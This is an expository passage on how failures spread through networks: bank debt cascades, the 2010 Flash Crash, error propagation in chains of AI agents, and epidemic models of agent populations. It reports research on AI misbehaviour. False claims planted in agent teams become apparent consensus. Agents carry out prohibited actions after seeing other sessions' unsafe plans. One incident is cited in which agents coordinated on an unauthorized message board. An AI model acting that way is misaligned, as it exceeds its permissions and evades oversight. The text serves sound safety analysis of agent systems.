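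Separating the groups saves five banks but shifts losses to outside creditors, such as depositors. When all ten banks fail, they absorb 30 of the loss and outside creditors lose 10. When only five fail, they absorb 15 and outside creditors lose 25. Whether the separation is worthwhile depends on how much damage a bank failure does beyond the money lost.

### How often debts alone bring down many banks

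These examples show that default cascades are possible. To find out whether they are likely, central banks have taken data on what banks owe each other, simulated one bank's failure, and run the clearing calculation. Upper (2011), in *Simulation Methods to Assess the Danger of Contagion in Interbank Markets*, reviewed these exercises and concluded that contagious defaults were unlikely, though not impossible in some countries, and that a cascade could bring down a substantial part of the banking system if one occurred. He also thought the simulations rested on very strong assumptions.

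Young and Glasserman (2014), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, reached a similar conclusion with very little information about the network, using only each bank's size, its leverage, and the fraction of its debts that it owes to other financial firms. Consider a bank with 100 of assets, all outside the banking system, and 5 of capital, which owes 30% of its debts to other banks. For its failure to bring down four banks like it, whose capital adds up to 20, it must pass on at least 20 of losses to other banks. Those banks hold 30% of its debts, so its creditors as a whole must lose at least 66.7. Its capital absorbs the first 5 of losses, so it must lose at least 71.7, or nearly three quarters of its assets.

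*How likely is contagion in financial networks?* compares the chance of contagion with the chance that the same four banks fail from separate shocks of their own, and calls contagion "weak" if it is no more likely. Losing 72% of one bank's assets is very rare. The result changes if banks differ greatly in size, since an ordinary bad year at a giant bank could wipe out the capital of several small ones. But with banks of similar size, the risk from debts alone looks modest.

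To explain why the 2008 crisis spread, Young and Glasserman point to mechanisms that enlarge losses as they pass through the network. One is the cost of bankruptcy, which includes legal fees and the lower prices that distressed sellers get for their assets. If bankruptcy consumes half the assets of every failing firm in the A, B and C chain, A pays only 2, B then has 5 and pays 2.5, and C loses 7.5, which raises the total loss from 6 to 10.5. Kabanov and Sidorenko (2022) add these costs to the clearing model in *An Axiomatic Viewpoint on the Rogers–Veraart and Suzuki–Elsinger Models of Systemic Risk* and note that they can also increase the number of failures.

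Losses can also spread without anyone missing a payment. The survey *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016) treats the near-collapse of the insurer AIG as the event of 2008 that came closest to a cascade of defaults. AIG had sold banks guarantees against losses on pools of mortgages. In many cases the pools never lost enough to trigger the guarantees, but the guarantees became more valuable as the mortgages got worse, and the banks demanded collateral to match. AIG ran out of money meeting those demands, and the US government rescued it. The clearing model would not include this loss, because nobody had yet failed to pay.

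Fear caused much of the remaining damage. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, a money-market fund that held its debt had to close, and investors then pulled money out of similar funds that held no Lehman debt. Glasserman and Young think the days afterwards looked more like a run than a chain of defaults. They add that uncertainty about who owed what to whom also caused contagion, since lenders who can't tell which firms are exposed have good reason to avoid them all.

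### Contagion through a shared market

Two firms that have never dealt with each other can harm each other if they own the same assets. Suppose a fund has shares worth 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money, and its lender limits its shares to 10 times its own money. If the shares fall by 1%, the fund has shares worth 99 and 9 of its own money, so it must sell shares worth 9 to meet the limit. When many funds do this at once, the price falls further and they all have to sell again. If each 1% fall leads to sales that push the price down by another 0.5%, an initial 1% fall grows to about 2%. If the sales push it down by another 0.9%, the total is about 10%.

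In August 2007, losses spread among funds run by computer models even though no debt linked them. Glasserman and Young describe how some funds, probably after losses on mortgages, sold their American shares because these were the easiest assets to sell. Other funds that held similar shares suffered large losses within days, and some closed.

The clearest case involving automated systems is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the two American market regulators, a fund company started a program that afternoon to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) bought some of the contracts and then began selling them quickly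 to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, though their total holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its previous close. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by 3 p.m. most prices had largely recovered. During the worst minutes, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60% away from those shortly before, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to spoofing (placing orders that he meant to cancel) in the same market. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash to blame on the selling program.

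This could happen without any firm being in default or any program having a bug. The selling program responded to volume as its designers intended, and most of the other programs presumably worked as intended too. The same problem developed more slowly among Kohli's simulated savings agents, which had automatic safety rules. AI agents may also face it outside finance. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe a market in which agents hire other agents and replace those that fail. One failure could set off a wave of replacements that overwhelms the market, or two barely competent agents could pass a task back and forth. They suggest waiting periods and rising fees for agents that reassign tasks too often, which would serve the same purpose as the five-second pause.

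### Money divides, but a mistake can be copied

A chain of agents can be drawn like a chain of debts, with an arrow from each agent to those that rely on its work, but the arithmetic of the clearing model doesn't carry over. Each row of the debt table *Π* adds up to 1 because a firm's creditors divide its shortfall among them. If a bank that is short by 100 has fifty equal creditors, each loses 2. But if an agent that looks up exchange rates sends a wrong rate to fifty agents, each gets the same wrong rate. The rows of a table showing how strongly each agent's error affects the others therefore need not add up to 1, and adding recipients need not weaken the error.

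A hub in a delegation network is dangerous in a way that a hub in a debt network need not be. Suppose fifty agents always trust one agent to supply a rate, and that agent is wrong on 2% of days. On those days all fifty get the wrong rate, just as they would if they shared a faulty model.

In other respects delegation is safer than debt. B's capital of 3 can absorb a loss only once, whereas an agent that spots a wrong figure can spot the next one too. A debt also remains until somebody pays it or bears the loss, while a correction can remove a mistake entirely. Instead of capital, an agent has a chance of noticing a mistake, so in principle the mistake might spread to hundreds of agents or stop at the next step.

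Mistakes can still cause ordinary financial losses. If an agent pays an invoice twice, somebody loses the amount of the invoice. When an error spreads, the mistaken information is copied, and the amount of money lost depends on what each recipient does with it.

### A ten-step chain

Suppose a task passes through ten agents, each of which introduces an error 2% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the task ends without an error with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. If a checker at each step catches and fixes half the errors, the error rate per step falls to 1%, and 90.4% of tasks end without an error.

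That calculation assumes the checker has an even chance of catching any error. Kim and colleagues found that an AI model tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Suppose that 60% of the worker's errors are of this kind and that the checker catches half of the others. It then catches only 20% of all errors instead of 50%, errors get through at 1.6% of steps, and 85.1% of tasks end without an error. Testing the checker on another model's mistakes might not reveal this problem.

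| Steps in the chain | No checker | Checker catches half of all errors | Checker shares 60% of the worker's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 85.1% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 81.8% | 72.4% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 60.5% | 44.6% |

Each figure is the share of tasks that end with no errors. Without a checker, each step would need an error rate of about 0.2% for 90% of fifty-step tasks to do so.

Shared errors between the workers have the opposite effect. If all ten workers in a chain go wrong on the same tasks, 98% of tasks finish without errors, because the errors fall on the few tasks that already contain one. This looks good for the owner of a single chain, but other companies' chains built on the same model are likely to fail on the same kind of task, which is the same common exposure as with the 1,000 agents.

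The table probably overstates the damage in one way, because many errors don't affect the result and a later agent may fix some of them even if checking isn't its job. It probably also understates the damage, because an agent that starts from a wrong premise may make further mistakes more than 2% of the time. Calculation alone can't show which effect is larger.

### Experiments with teams of agents

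In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deliberately made some language-model agents in a team unreliable and compared three ways of organising the team. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent supervised two others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures, a chain and a flat group of equals. A supervisor that sees two versions of the work has some chance of noticing that they differ, whereas an agent in a chain sees only one.

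Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in six kinds of workflow, including chains, votes, debates and hierarchies. The agents, all running on one of three Qwen models of different sizes, answered questions that required combining facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared task input and reached every agent that read it, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it.

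In these teams, a common exposure did several times more damage than contagion from one agent. The largest model was the most accurate in every configuration, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all its agents received the error. On one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh workflow but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback. These starting accuracies are low, and teams that get most questions wrong even without the error may be a poor guide to how stronger teams fail.

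Yu and colleagues also built something close to a debt table for errors. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and scored how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores they estimated, for each agent, how strongly a change in its input alters its output, and for each link, how strongly one agent's output alters the next agent's input. If *W* is the table of combined effects along the links, the total effect of an error inside the team is proportional to

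I + *W* + *W*² + *W*³ + …

where I is the direct effect on the agents that receive the error, *W* is the effect one link further on, *W*² two links further on, and so on. The sum stops at the length of the longest path. Unlike the clearing equation, it has no cap at what an agent "has", and the rows of *W* need not add up to 1.

The predictions ranked situations well by how sensitive the team was to the error. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85 on the three models, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a direct estimate from planted error to final answer, which ignored the links. The predictions were much less accurate about the size of the effect. Their average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the direct estimate's 0.25 to 0.26. An engineer could use a method like this to judge which of two designs is more fragile, but not how often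 either will fail.

Yu and colleagues' method also helped with repairs. They disabled selected agents in six workflows, which cut accuracy from about 32% to 17%, and then restored only one agent's instructions. Choosing that agent with their method brought accuracy back to 31%. Picking the agent whose work had changed most did less well, because that agent was often passing on another agent's mistake. One reason for caution is that other language models did the scoring. Yu and colleagues checked their main scorer against two stronger models and found close agreement on factual errors and weaker agreement on hallucinations (statements a model makes up), but they note that this check does not cover the scores behind their main predictions.

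Errors do not always grow as they pass between agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed individual claims through chains of three agents, each refining the previous agent's text. The study's hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. One possible explanation is that agents remove some true claims along with the doubtful ones. The loss of accuracy is small and could matter in much longer chains if it continued at the same rate, but two handovers are too few to show whether it would.

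Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found much more alarming behaviour. They planted a single false statement in a team of agents, which repeated it to one another until it looked like a consensus, causing widespread failure. The results may differ because Xie and colleagues were designing an attack, while Jamshidi and colleagues were watching ordinary refinement. An agent that rereads a text looking for mistakes has a decent chance of removing one, but an agent that receives the same claim from three others has what looks like three pieces of evidence, even though all three may have got it from the same place. To address this, Xie and colleagues tested a layer that records which message each claim came from, so that the agents' repetitions count as one source.

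*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) most directly tests whether an error is diluted as it spreads to more agents. Six copies of the model grok-4.3 answered two-choice questions about invented facts. Each copy had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and the experimenters made one copy assert the wrong answer, labelled as 0.80 reliable. That copy converted an average of 0.667 neighbours when it had two, 1.333 when it had four and 1.667 when it had five. The share converted was one third every time, so telling more agents did not dilute the error.

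That one third comes from the experiment's design, however. In all 420 decisions the model chose the source with the higher stated reliability, and two of the six private sources had a stated reliability below 0.80. The experiment therefore shows how copying works when every agent follows that rule, but not how easily agents believe each other in practice. In a smaller set of full runs, the error eventually reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, compared with 33% when each had four or five. In the sparser network, agents that trusted their own sources sometimes kept the error from reaching an agent that would have believed it.

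### Passing authority and liability down the chain

Companies could make each link in a long chain of delegated tasks answerable for the next, as people already do with subcontractors. Tomašev and colleagues describe how this would work. If A hires B, and B hires C for part of the job, A has no contract with C and usually cannot watch it. B must therefore check C's work and give A a signed record of the check together with the result. A checks B's own part of the job and confirms that B verified C's. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B, and B claims from C.

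Their proposal turns an error back into a debt, so the clearing model applies again. Suppose that C's mistake costs A 100, that B has 30 and that C has 20. C pays B 20, B pays A 50, and A bears the remaining 50. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put down a deposit before starting work, which would act like a bank's capital. But the deposit also has to cover copied errors. If C gave the same wrong answer to fifty clients who each lost 100, its 20 would have to cover claims of 5,000, and each client would recover 0.4.

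A signed record proves that B says it checked C, which helps settle who is to blame, but it doesn't prove that the check was any good. If B and C run on the same model, B may approve the mistakes that C is likely to make. Tomašev and colleagues partly address this by requiring that a task be split up until someone can verify each piece, for example with an automated test. That works for code but much less well for a legal opinion or a marketing plan.

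They also worry that a person at the top of a long chain cannot reasonably inspect the tenth subcontractor. They propose a "liability firebreak", where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. Like splitting the ten banks into two groups, this limits how far a problem can travel but concentrates the losses. An agent that accepts full liability is in effect selling insurance against errors that can strike many clients at once, and AIG was ruined by selling insurance against losses of that kind.

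Limits on authority can help where liability cannot. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, an agent that delegates part of a task may pass on only the permissions that part needs, so an attacker who takes over the last agent in the chain gains little. If an agent starts behaving oddly, the system withdraws permissions all the way down the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes forms of delegation that software could enforce, including authority that expires, applies only under stated conditions, needs several people's approval, or can be passed down only a fixed number of steps. In the example with a 2% error rate, a limit of three steps would leave 94.1% of tasks clean instead of 81.7%, provided that dividing the work into fewer steps didn't make each one harder.

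*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who issues her agent a digital credential to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The credential names her as the accountable owner and expires automatically, and she can cancel it early. This protects Alice well but does less for the market, because a thousand people with the same agent and the same limit could still sell $50 million of shares in the same minute. Regulators would need to limit the total, but nobody in this design adds up the amounts that the credentials authorize.

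Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests begin to approve them without looking, and they suggest that agents ask a person only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also warn against putting a person into the chain merely to take the blame for decisions that person cannot really control. Competition makes these problems worse, because agents that skip their checks are cheaper and faster. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore make some checks compulsory for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data, where customers choosing on price might otherwise push every provider towards fewer checks.

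## Epidemic models: when a fault spreads faster than it is corrected

An error in the ten-step chain could travel no further than the last step, but many groups of agents have no last step. They write to shared files, answer one another and read text that draws on their own earlier answers, so an error can circulate until something removes it. It takes over if agents pass it on faster than it is corrected, and otherwise dies out. Epidemiologists have modelled this kind of spread since the 1920s.

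### The reproduction number

The standard model sorts a population into three groups. Susceptible members can catch the infection, infected members can pass it on, and recovered members can do neither. Call the three shares *s*, *i* and *z*. Suppose that each infected member has *β* contacts a day of the kind that would infect a susceptible person, and recovers at a rate of *γ* a day, so that the average infection lasts 1/*γ* days. If people meet at random, a fraction *s* of those contacts are with someone susceptible, and the shares change as follows:

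d*s*/d*t* = −*β* · *s* · *i*

d*i*/d*t* = *β* · *s* · *i* − *γ* · *i*

d*z*/d*t* = *γ* · *i*

The infected share grows while *β* · *s* is greater than *γ*. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so *s* is close to 1 and the infection spreads if *β*/*γ* is above 1. That ratio is the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new cases that one case causes. If each case makes 0.4 infectious contacts a day for five days, *R* is 2.

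Dividing the first equation by the third removes time and gives d*s*/d*z* = −*R* · *s*, which means that the susceptible share shrinks as e^(−*R* · *z*). When the outbreak ends nobody is infected, so *s* is 1 − *z*, and the share that ever caught the infection satisfies the final-size equation:

*z* = 1 − e^(−*R* · *z*)

| *R* | Share ever infected | Largest share infected at once | Steady share infected if recovery gives no immunity |
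|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 1.5% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 30% | 67% |

Raising *R* from 1.2 to 2 multiplies the total number infected by about two and a half and the peak number infected at once by ten. A team that can repair only so many agents a day has more reason to worry about the peak. At an *R* of 2, the number of infected members starts to fall once half the population has caught the infection, because each case then meets half as many susceptible members as at the start. Those already infected keep infecting others until the total reaches 80%.

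The last column is for the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, a variant in which members who recover can be reinfected immediately. There are therefore always members left to infect, and the infected share settles at 1 − 1/*R*.

When *R* is below 1, one case leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases, including itself. That is 2 cases at an *R* of 0.5 and 10 at 0.9, so a system below the threshold can still have damaging clusters.

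The same arithmetic gives the amount of checking a system needs. If *R* is 2, a check that always works must protect more than half of the agents to bring *R* below 1. A check that catches half of all errors brings *R* down only to 1, even if every agent uses it. In the ten-step chain, the checker that shared 60% of the worker's errors caught only 20% of all the worker's errors, which would leave *R* at 1.6.

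### When members differ

Children meet more people than pensioners do, just as an agent that delegates work reaches more agents than one that only carries it out. Epidemiologists account for such differences with a next-generation matrix. The review *Mathematical epidemiology* defines the entry in row *i* and column *j* as the number of new infections in group *i* that one infected member of group *j* causes. *R* is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which cases multiply each generation once each group's share of cases has stabilized.

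Suppose a company has one coordinating agent for every ten workers. On average, a coordinator with a false belief passes it to 4 workers before somebody corrects it, and a misled worker passes it to 0.3 coordinators. Coordinators don't write to each other, and neither do workers.

| | Caused by one misled coordinator | Caused by one misled worker |
|---|---|---|
| New misled coordinators | 0 | 0.3 |
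| New misled workers | 4 | 0 |

One misled coordinator misleads 4 workers, who each mislead an average of 0.3 coordinators, or 1.2 in total. Cases therefore grow by 20% every two generations, and *R* is √1.2, or about 1.1. The belief spreads even though the average agent in this company misleads only 0.64 others. That average is too low because it counts one coordinator for every ten workers, while coordinators make up a much larger share of the agents that are misled. If each misled worker passed the belief to 0.2 coordinators instead of 0.3, *R* would fall to 0.89 and the belief would die out, although every misled coordinator would still mislead 4 workers.

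*Computing R0 of dynamic models by a definition-based method* describes how to get the matrix from a model's rates. The modeller writes the equations for the infected groups, puts the rates of new infection in a matrix *F* and the rates of all other changes in a matrix *V*, and finds the largest eigenvalue of *FV*⁻¹. With one infected group, *F* is *β* and *V* is *γ*, so the result is again *β*/*γ*.

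### Hubs and the vanishing threshold

A member with 200 links is far more likely to catch an infection than a member with 4, and can then pass it on along all 200. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) calculates how this affects the threshold in the SIS model. It covers scale-free networks such as the internet, where a few members have hundreds of times the average number of links. The paper defines *λ* as the rate of infection along each link divided by the rate of cure.

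If every member has the same number of links, *k*, the equations imply that an infection persists when *λ* is above 1/*k*. If members have different numbers of links, the threshold is the average of *k* divided by the average of *k*². For 1,000 agents with 6 links each, the threshold is 0.167. If ten of those agents have 200 links and the rest have 4, the average number of links hardly changes, but the threshold drops to 0.014. In a scale-free network, the average of *k*² grows without limit as the network grows, so the threshold falls towards zero and any infection can persist, however weak.

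An infection that persists may still be rare. For a network with an average of six links per member, the approximate formula in their paper gives an infected share of about 7% when *λ* is 0.1 and about 0.25% when *λ* is 0.05.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought this explained a puzzle about computer viruses. Of 814 viruses that the trade journal Virus Bulletin had recorded between 1996 and 2000, most disappeared within two months. The survivors lasted for a long time at very low levels, with a typical lifetime of about 14 months for some kinds, even though antivirus software for a new virus usually appeared within days or weeks. The researchers concluded that how long a virus lasted depended more on whether people took precautions than on how soon a cure existed. A false figure could easily persist in the same way if a company has corrected it at its source but other people's agents have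 already saved it.

Two later results qualify the finding. According to the review *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks*, any finite network has a threshold above zero. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) found that when members become immune after recovery, the threshold vanishes only on scale-free networks. When they can catch the infection again, it vanishes on a wider class of networks, presumably because a hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting one another. AI agents may well be closer to the second case.

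### When most cases infect nobody

Some people spread a disease much more than others, and Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, showed from outbreak data that these differences strongly affect how a disease emerges. In their model, each case has its own expected number of onward infections, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean *R* and dispersion parameter *k* (not the number of links). The actual number then varies by chance around that expected value. A low *k* means that a few cases cause most infections. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives values of 0.16 for SARS, 0.26 for MERS and about 0.1 for the original strain of the virus that causes COVID-19. When *k* is that small, it roughly equals the fraction of cases that cause 80% of infections.

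Two diseases can have the same *R* and behave differently. Suppose *R* is 2. If every case is equally infectious, 14% of cases infect nobody, and an outbreak that starts from one case dies out about 20% of the time. If infectiousness varies widely between cases, with a *k* of 0.16, 66% of cases infect nobody and the outbreak dies out about 84% of the time. Ten separate introductions would still have an 83% chance of starting at least one lasting outbreak, so a company that has seen nine errors die out has learned little about whether *R* is above 1. A large outbreak doesn't prove that *R* is above 1 either, since *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that very uneven spreading can produce large outbreaks even when *R* is below 1.

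Estimates of *k* are uncertain. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* put it at 0.70, seven times the figure above, using 9,120 confirmed COVID-19 cases in China. One cause of such gaps is missing data on cases that infected nobody. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* found that estimates rose about tenfold when the calculation left out the cases at the ends of recorded chains. An engineer who traces a visible failure backwards through the logs has the same problem, because she never sees the agents that received the error and did not pass it on. Logs that record every message would let her count those agents, whereas few contact tracers can count every case that infected nobody.

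There is some evidence that infection spreads unevenly among AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured the reproduction number *R* and the dispersion parameter *k* in simulated populations of language-model agents. The most infectious fifth of agents caused 62% of the spread, and *R* fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out.

### A false claim among 32 agents

Niu and colleagues built a model of this kind for ordinary mistakes. It follows one false claim that can be checked. An agent is susceptible until it receives a message carrying the claim, which makes it exposed. It then either rejects the claim or adopts it, which means repeating it or acting on it as true. An agent that has adopted the claim may later correct it, but it may also lose the correction and become susceptible again. An agent may also check the claim before anybody sends it.

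If all agents are alike and each has *d* links, the reproduction number of the claim is

*R* = *q* · *τ* · *d*

*τ* is the exposure that one misled agent causes along each link before correcting itself. The susceptibility, *q*, is the share of agents that have no correction, multiplied by the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. If 80% have no correction and 40% of exposed agents adopt the claim, *q* is 0.32. Checking in advance lowers the 80%, scepticism towards messages lowers the 40%, and quick correction lowers *τ*. When agents differ, a next-generation matrix replaces the product, and its entries combine the recipient's *q* with the sender's *τ* on each link.

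The formula captures only the harm from links, but agents also need them to compare answers. In Niu and colleagues' example there are 32 agents. Each has a private signal that is right 65% of the time, hears one such signal from each neighbour, and adopts the majority answer. An agent with four neighbours is right 76% of the time. It needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

With *τ* set at 0.12 per link, *R* at 16 links is 1.92 · *q*, which stays below 1 only if *q* is below 0.52.

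| Susceptibility *q* | *R* at 16 links | *R* at 24 links | *R* at 31 links (everyone linked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 2.48 |

With the most sceptical agents, false claims don't spread in any network, so a designer can add as many links as accuracy requires. With a susceptibility of 1/3, giving each agent between 16 and 24 links makes the network accurate enough without letting false claims spread. Once susceptibility passes 0.52, every network that is accurate enough also lets false claims spread, so a designer would have to make the agents more sceptical, speed up corrections or accept less accuracy. All these numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

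The threshold is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulated outbreaks and counted one as large if at least 7 of the 32 agents adopted the claim. With a susceptibility of 1/3, 4.6% of outbreaks were large at 16 links (*R* = 0.64) and 19.6% at 30 links (*R* = 1.2). With a susceptibility of 2/3, the shares were 27% and 58%. In a group this small, getting *R* below 1 makes large outbreaks rarer but doesn't rule them out.

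The most important assumption is that the agents' signals are independent. Hossain and colleagues studied AI judges so similar that no number of them would be worth more than about five independent ones. A majority of five independent signals, each right 65% of the time, is right 76% of the time. If the 32 agents were that similar, no number of links would get them to 90%, and the safe range in the table would be empty even at the lowest susceptibility. Agents that share a model therefore lose much of the benefit of the links but still face the risk of spread.

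### A fixed budget of messages

The trade-off depends on what happens to an agent's messages when it gains a neighbour. In the example above, every new link carries as much traffic as the old ones, so an agent with twice as many links causes twice as much exposure. Niu and colleagues also considered a sender with a fixed total budget, *b*, that it divides among its neighbours. Each link then carries *b*/*d*, and

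*R* = *q* · (*b*/*d*) · *d* = *q* · *b*

The number of links cancels out, so with a budget of 1.8 and a susceptibility of 1/3, *R* is 0.6 in both sparse and dense networks. This holds for any network in which all agents are equally susceptible and each can send to at least one other. Density still affected the simulations a little because they were finite. At a susceptibility of 2/3, the share of runs with a large outbreak varied between 16% and 28% depending on the number of links, though *R* was always 1.2.

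Meloni, Arenas and Moreno (2009), in *Traffic-driven Epidemic Spreading in Finite-size Scale-Free Networks*, found something similar for infections that travel with a network's traffic. Heavier traffic lowered the threshold, and limiting how much each node could deliver caused congestion, which slowed the infection.

A fixed budget seems to fit an agent that consults colleagues one at a time, but it fits poorly for an agent that posts to a shared board, where a message takes the same effort whether it reaches five readers or five hundred. A designer who wants the accuracy of many links without more spread could limit how many messages each agent sends, but each neighbour would then hear less, and Niu and colleagues did not work out how that would affect accuracy.

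The six-agent experiment kept the exposure per link fixed, and the planted error converted an average of 1.333 neighbours when each agent had four links and 1.667 when each had five. If those were reproduction numbers, the error should have kept spreading in both networks, but it stopped after one or two steps. With five links, every agent heard the error directly from the planted source, so all the agents that were going to believe it did so at once, and none were left to convert. First-generation counts from such a small group are a poor estimate of *R* in a large one.

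### Unsafe behaviour passed between sessions

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab apply the same mathematics to prohibited actions. They had in mind incidents such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. They treat each session (one run of an agent, with its own record of the conversation) like a person who can fall ill. A session can become unsafe on its own (mutation) or pick up an unsafe plan from another session (contagion). It can also return to safe behaviour.

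For sessions of type *a* passing plans to sessions of type *b*, the entry in their next-generation matrix is

*K*(from *a* to *b*) = (*λ* / *γ*) · *q*

where *λ* is the rate at which one affected session of type *a* passes material to sessions of type *b*, *γ* is the rate at which affected sessions of type *a* recover or somebody contains them, and *q* is the chance that the recipient acts on what it receives or repeats it. *R* is the largest eigenvalue of *K*. If all sessions are alike, *R* is *q* multiplied by the number of sessions that one affected session reaches before it stops.

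The model separates how often faults start from how far they spread. Suppose one decision in 100,000 makes a session go wrong unprompted, and a company's agents make a million decisions a day, so about ten sessions go wrong unprompted each day. If *R* is 0.9, about 100 sessions are eventually affected, including the original ten. Halving the rate of unprompted failures cuts that total to about 50, while halving *R* cuts it to about 18. If *R* is above 1, making unprompted failures rarer only delays the first large outbreak.

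On 20 test scenarios with four models, agents carried out a prohibited action in 0 to 5% of normal tasks and in 40 to 95% after exposure to another session's unsafe work in progress. Wu and colleagues did not measure *R* or observe a cascade. No agent passed anything on to a third, and the researchers had no data on how often real sessions read one another's work or how quickly those sessions recover. They note that even the low figures for normal tasks are imprecise, because 0 failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

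The 40 to 95% comes from scenarios the researchers wrote and exposures they arranged, and it counts only prohibited actions that agents carried out, not sessions that merely repeated the plan. It is therefore an unreliable estimate of *q*. If it were accurate, an affected session would need to reach only between one and two and a half others for *R* to pass 1. The experiment still gives good reason to doubt that an agent behaving well when left alone will also resist a bad example.

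### A loop that always looks supercritical

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, claims to have observed a supercritical system. Three agents, all running on a DeepSeek model, choose among five ways of answering, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. One agent compares pairs of another's answers, and the judged agent shifts towards whichever approach wins. After 20 rounds, Liu measures how far the judged agent's preferences have moved relative to where they began. The resulting coefficients range from 0.14 to 0.30, and Liu describes them as averages over two runs in one place and over four in another. Liu puts the coefficients in a three-by-three matrix, finds a largest eigenvalue of 1.39, and concludes that preferences would cascade if all three agents judged one another.

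Most of that 1.39 comes from the diagonal, where Liu sets each agent's influence on itself to 1. This adds 1 to every eigenvalue. If two agents influence each other with a strength of 0.2, the largest eigenvalue is 1.2 with ones on the diagonal and 0.2 with zeros. With a strength of 0.001, the ones would still give 1.001, so any influence at all puts the system above the threshold. A diagonal entry in a next-generation matrix counts new cases within the same group, but an agent that keeps its own preference has not infected anybody.

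Liu acknowledges that this makes the test "nearly tautological" and recalculates with zeros on the diagonal. The largest eigenvalue is then 0.391 for the three DeepSeek agents and 0.296 for a group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. Liu says that the classification survives the change, but both figures are far below Liu's new threshold of 1, so by the corrected measure the influence dies out in both groups.

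The coefficients may not measure influence. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the average coefficient was 0.169, higher than the 0.149 for real judges in the mixed group. Liu argues that the matrix as a whole still distinguishes coin flips from real judges, because its largest eigenvalue was about 1.19 for coin flips, lower than for either group of real judges. That figure is hard to reconcile with the coefficients, since an average of 0.169 among three agents would ordinarily give a largest eigenvalue of about 1.34.

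The coefficient measures how far an agent moved but not in which direction, so it counts two judges that pull an agent opposite ways as reinforcing each other. It also counts random drift as contagion. Liu did only one run with the group in which everyone judges everyone, and the diversity of the agents' approaches fell by between 0.9% and 1.6%. That could be a small real effect or noise, but either way it is too small to call a cascade.

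### What a contact is

For influenza, a contact is roughly a conversation at close range, and a person can have only a limited number in a day. For an agent, a contact happens when it reads something that another agent wrote. The text may be days old, and any number of agents can read it. People and agents may also change their contacts during an outbreak, which the standard equations leave out.

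Agents can also come into contact without anyone intending it. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups that researchers use to test agents. In one, two test runs in separate software containers could exchange data over a network they shared by default. The same exchange failed in another setup, which gave each project its own network. A shared network shows only that contact is possible, and an epidemic model also requires an estimate of how often it happens.

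The next-generation matrix can also mislead when agents work in a fixed order. In a one-way pipeline with no loops, no error returns to an agent that has already handled it, so the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, *R*, is exactly 0 however many agents the error reaches. If one agent sends a wrong exchange rate to fifty others and none of them passes it on, *R* is still 0. For pipelines, the better measure is the sum of effects along paths, which Yu and colleagues calculated. *R* becomes useful once agents write to places that they or earlier agents read from.

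The final-size equation also assumes a closed population. In a town with a fixed number of people, an outbreak slows as fewer of them remain susceptible. A company can start a thousand new sessions in an hour, all of them susceptible, so a fault that would have died out in a fixed group may keep spreading.

### What recovery is

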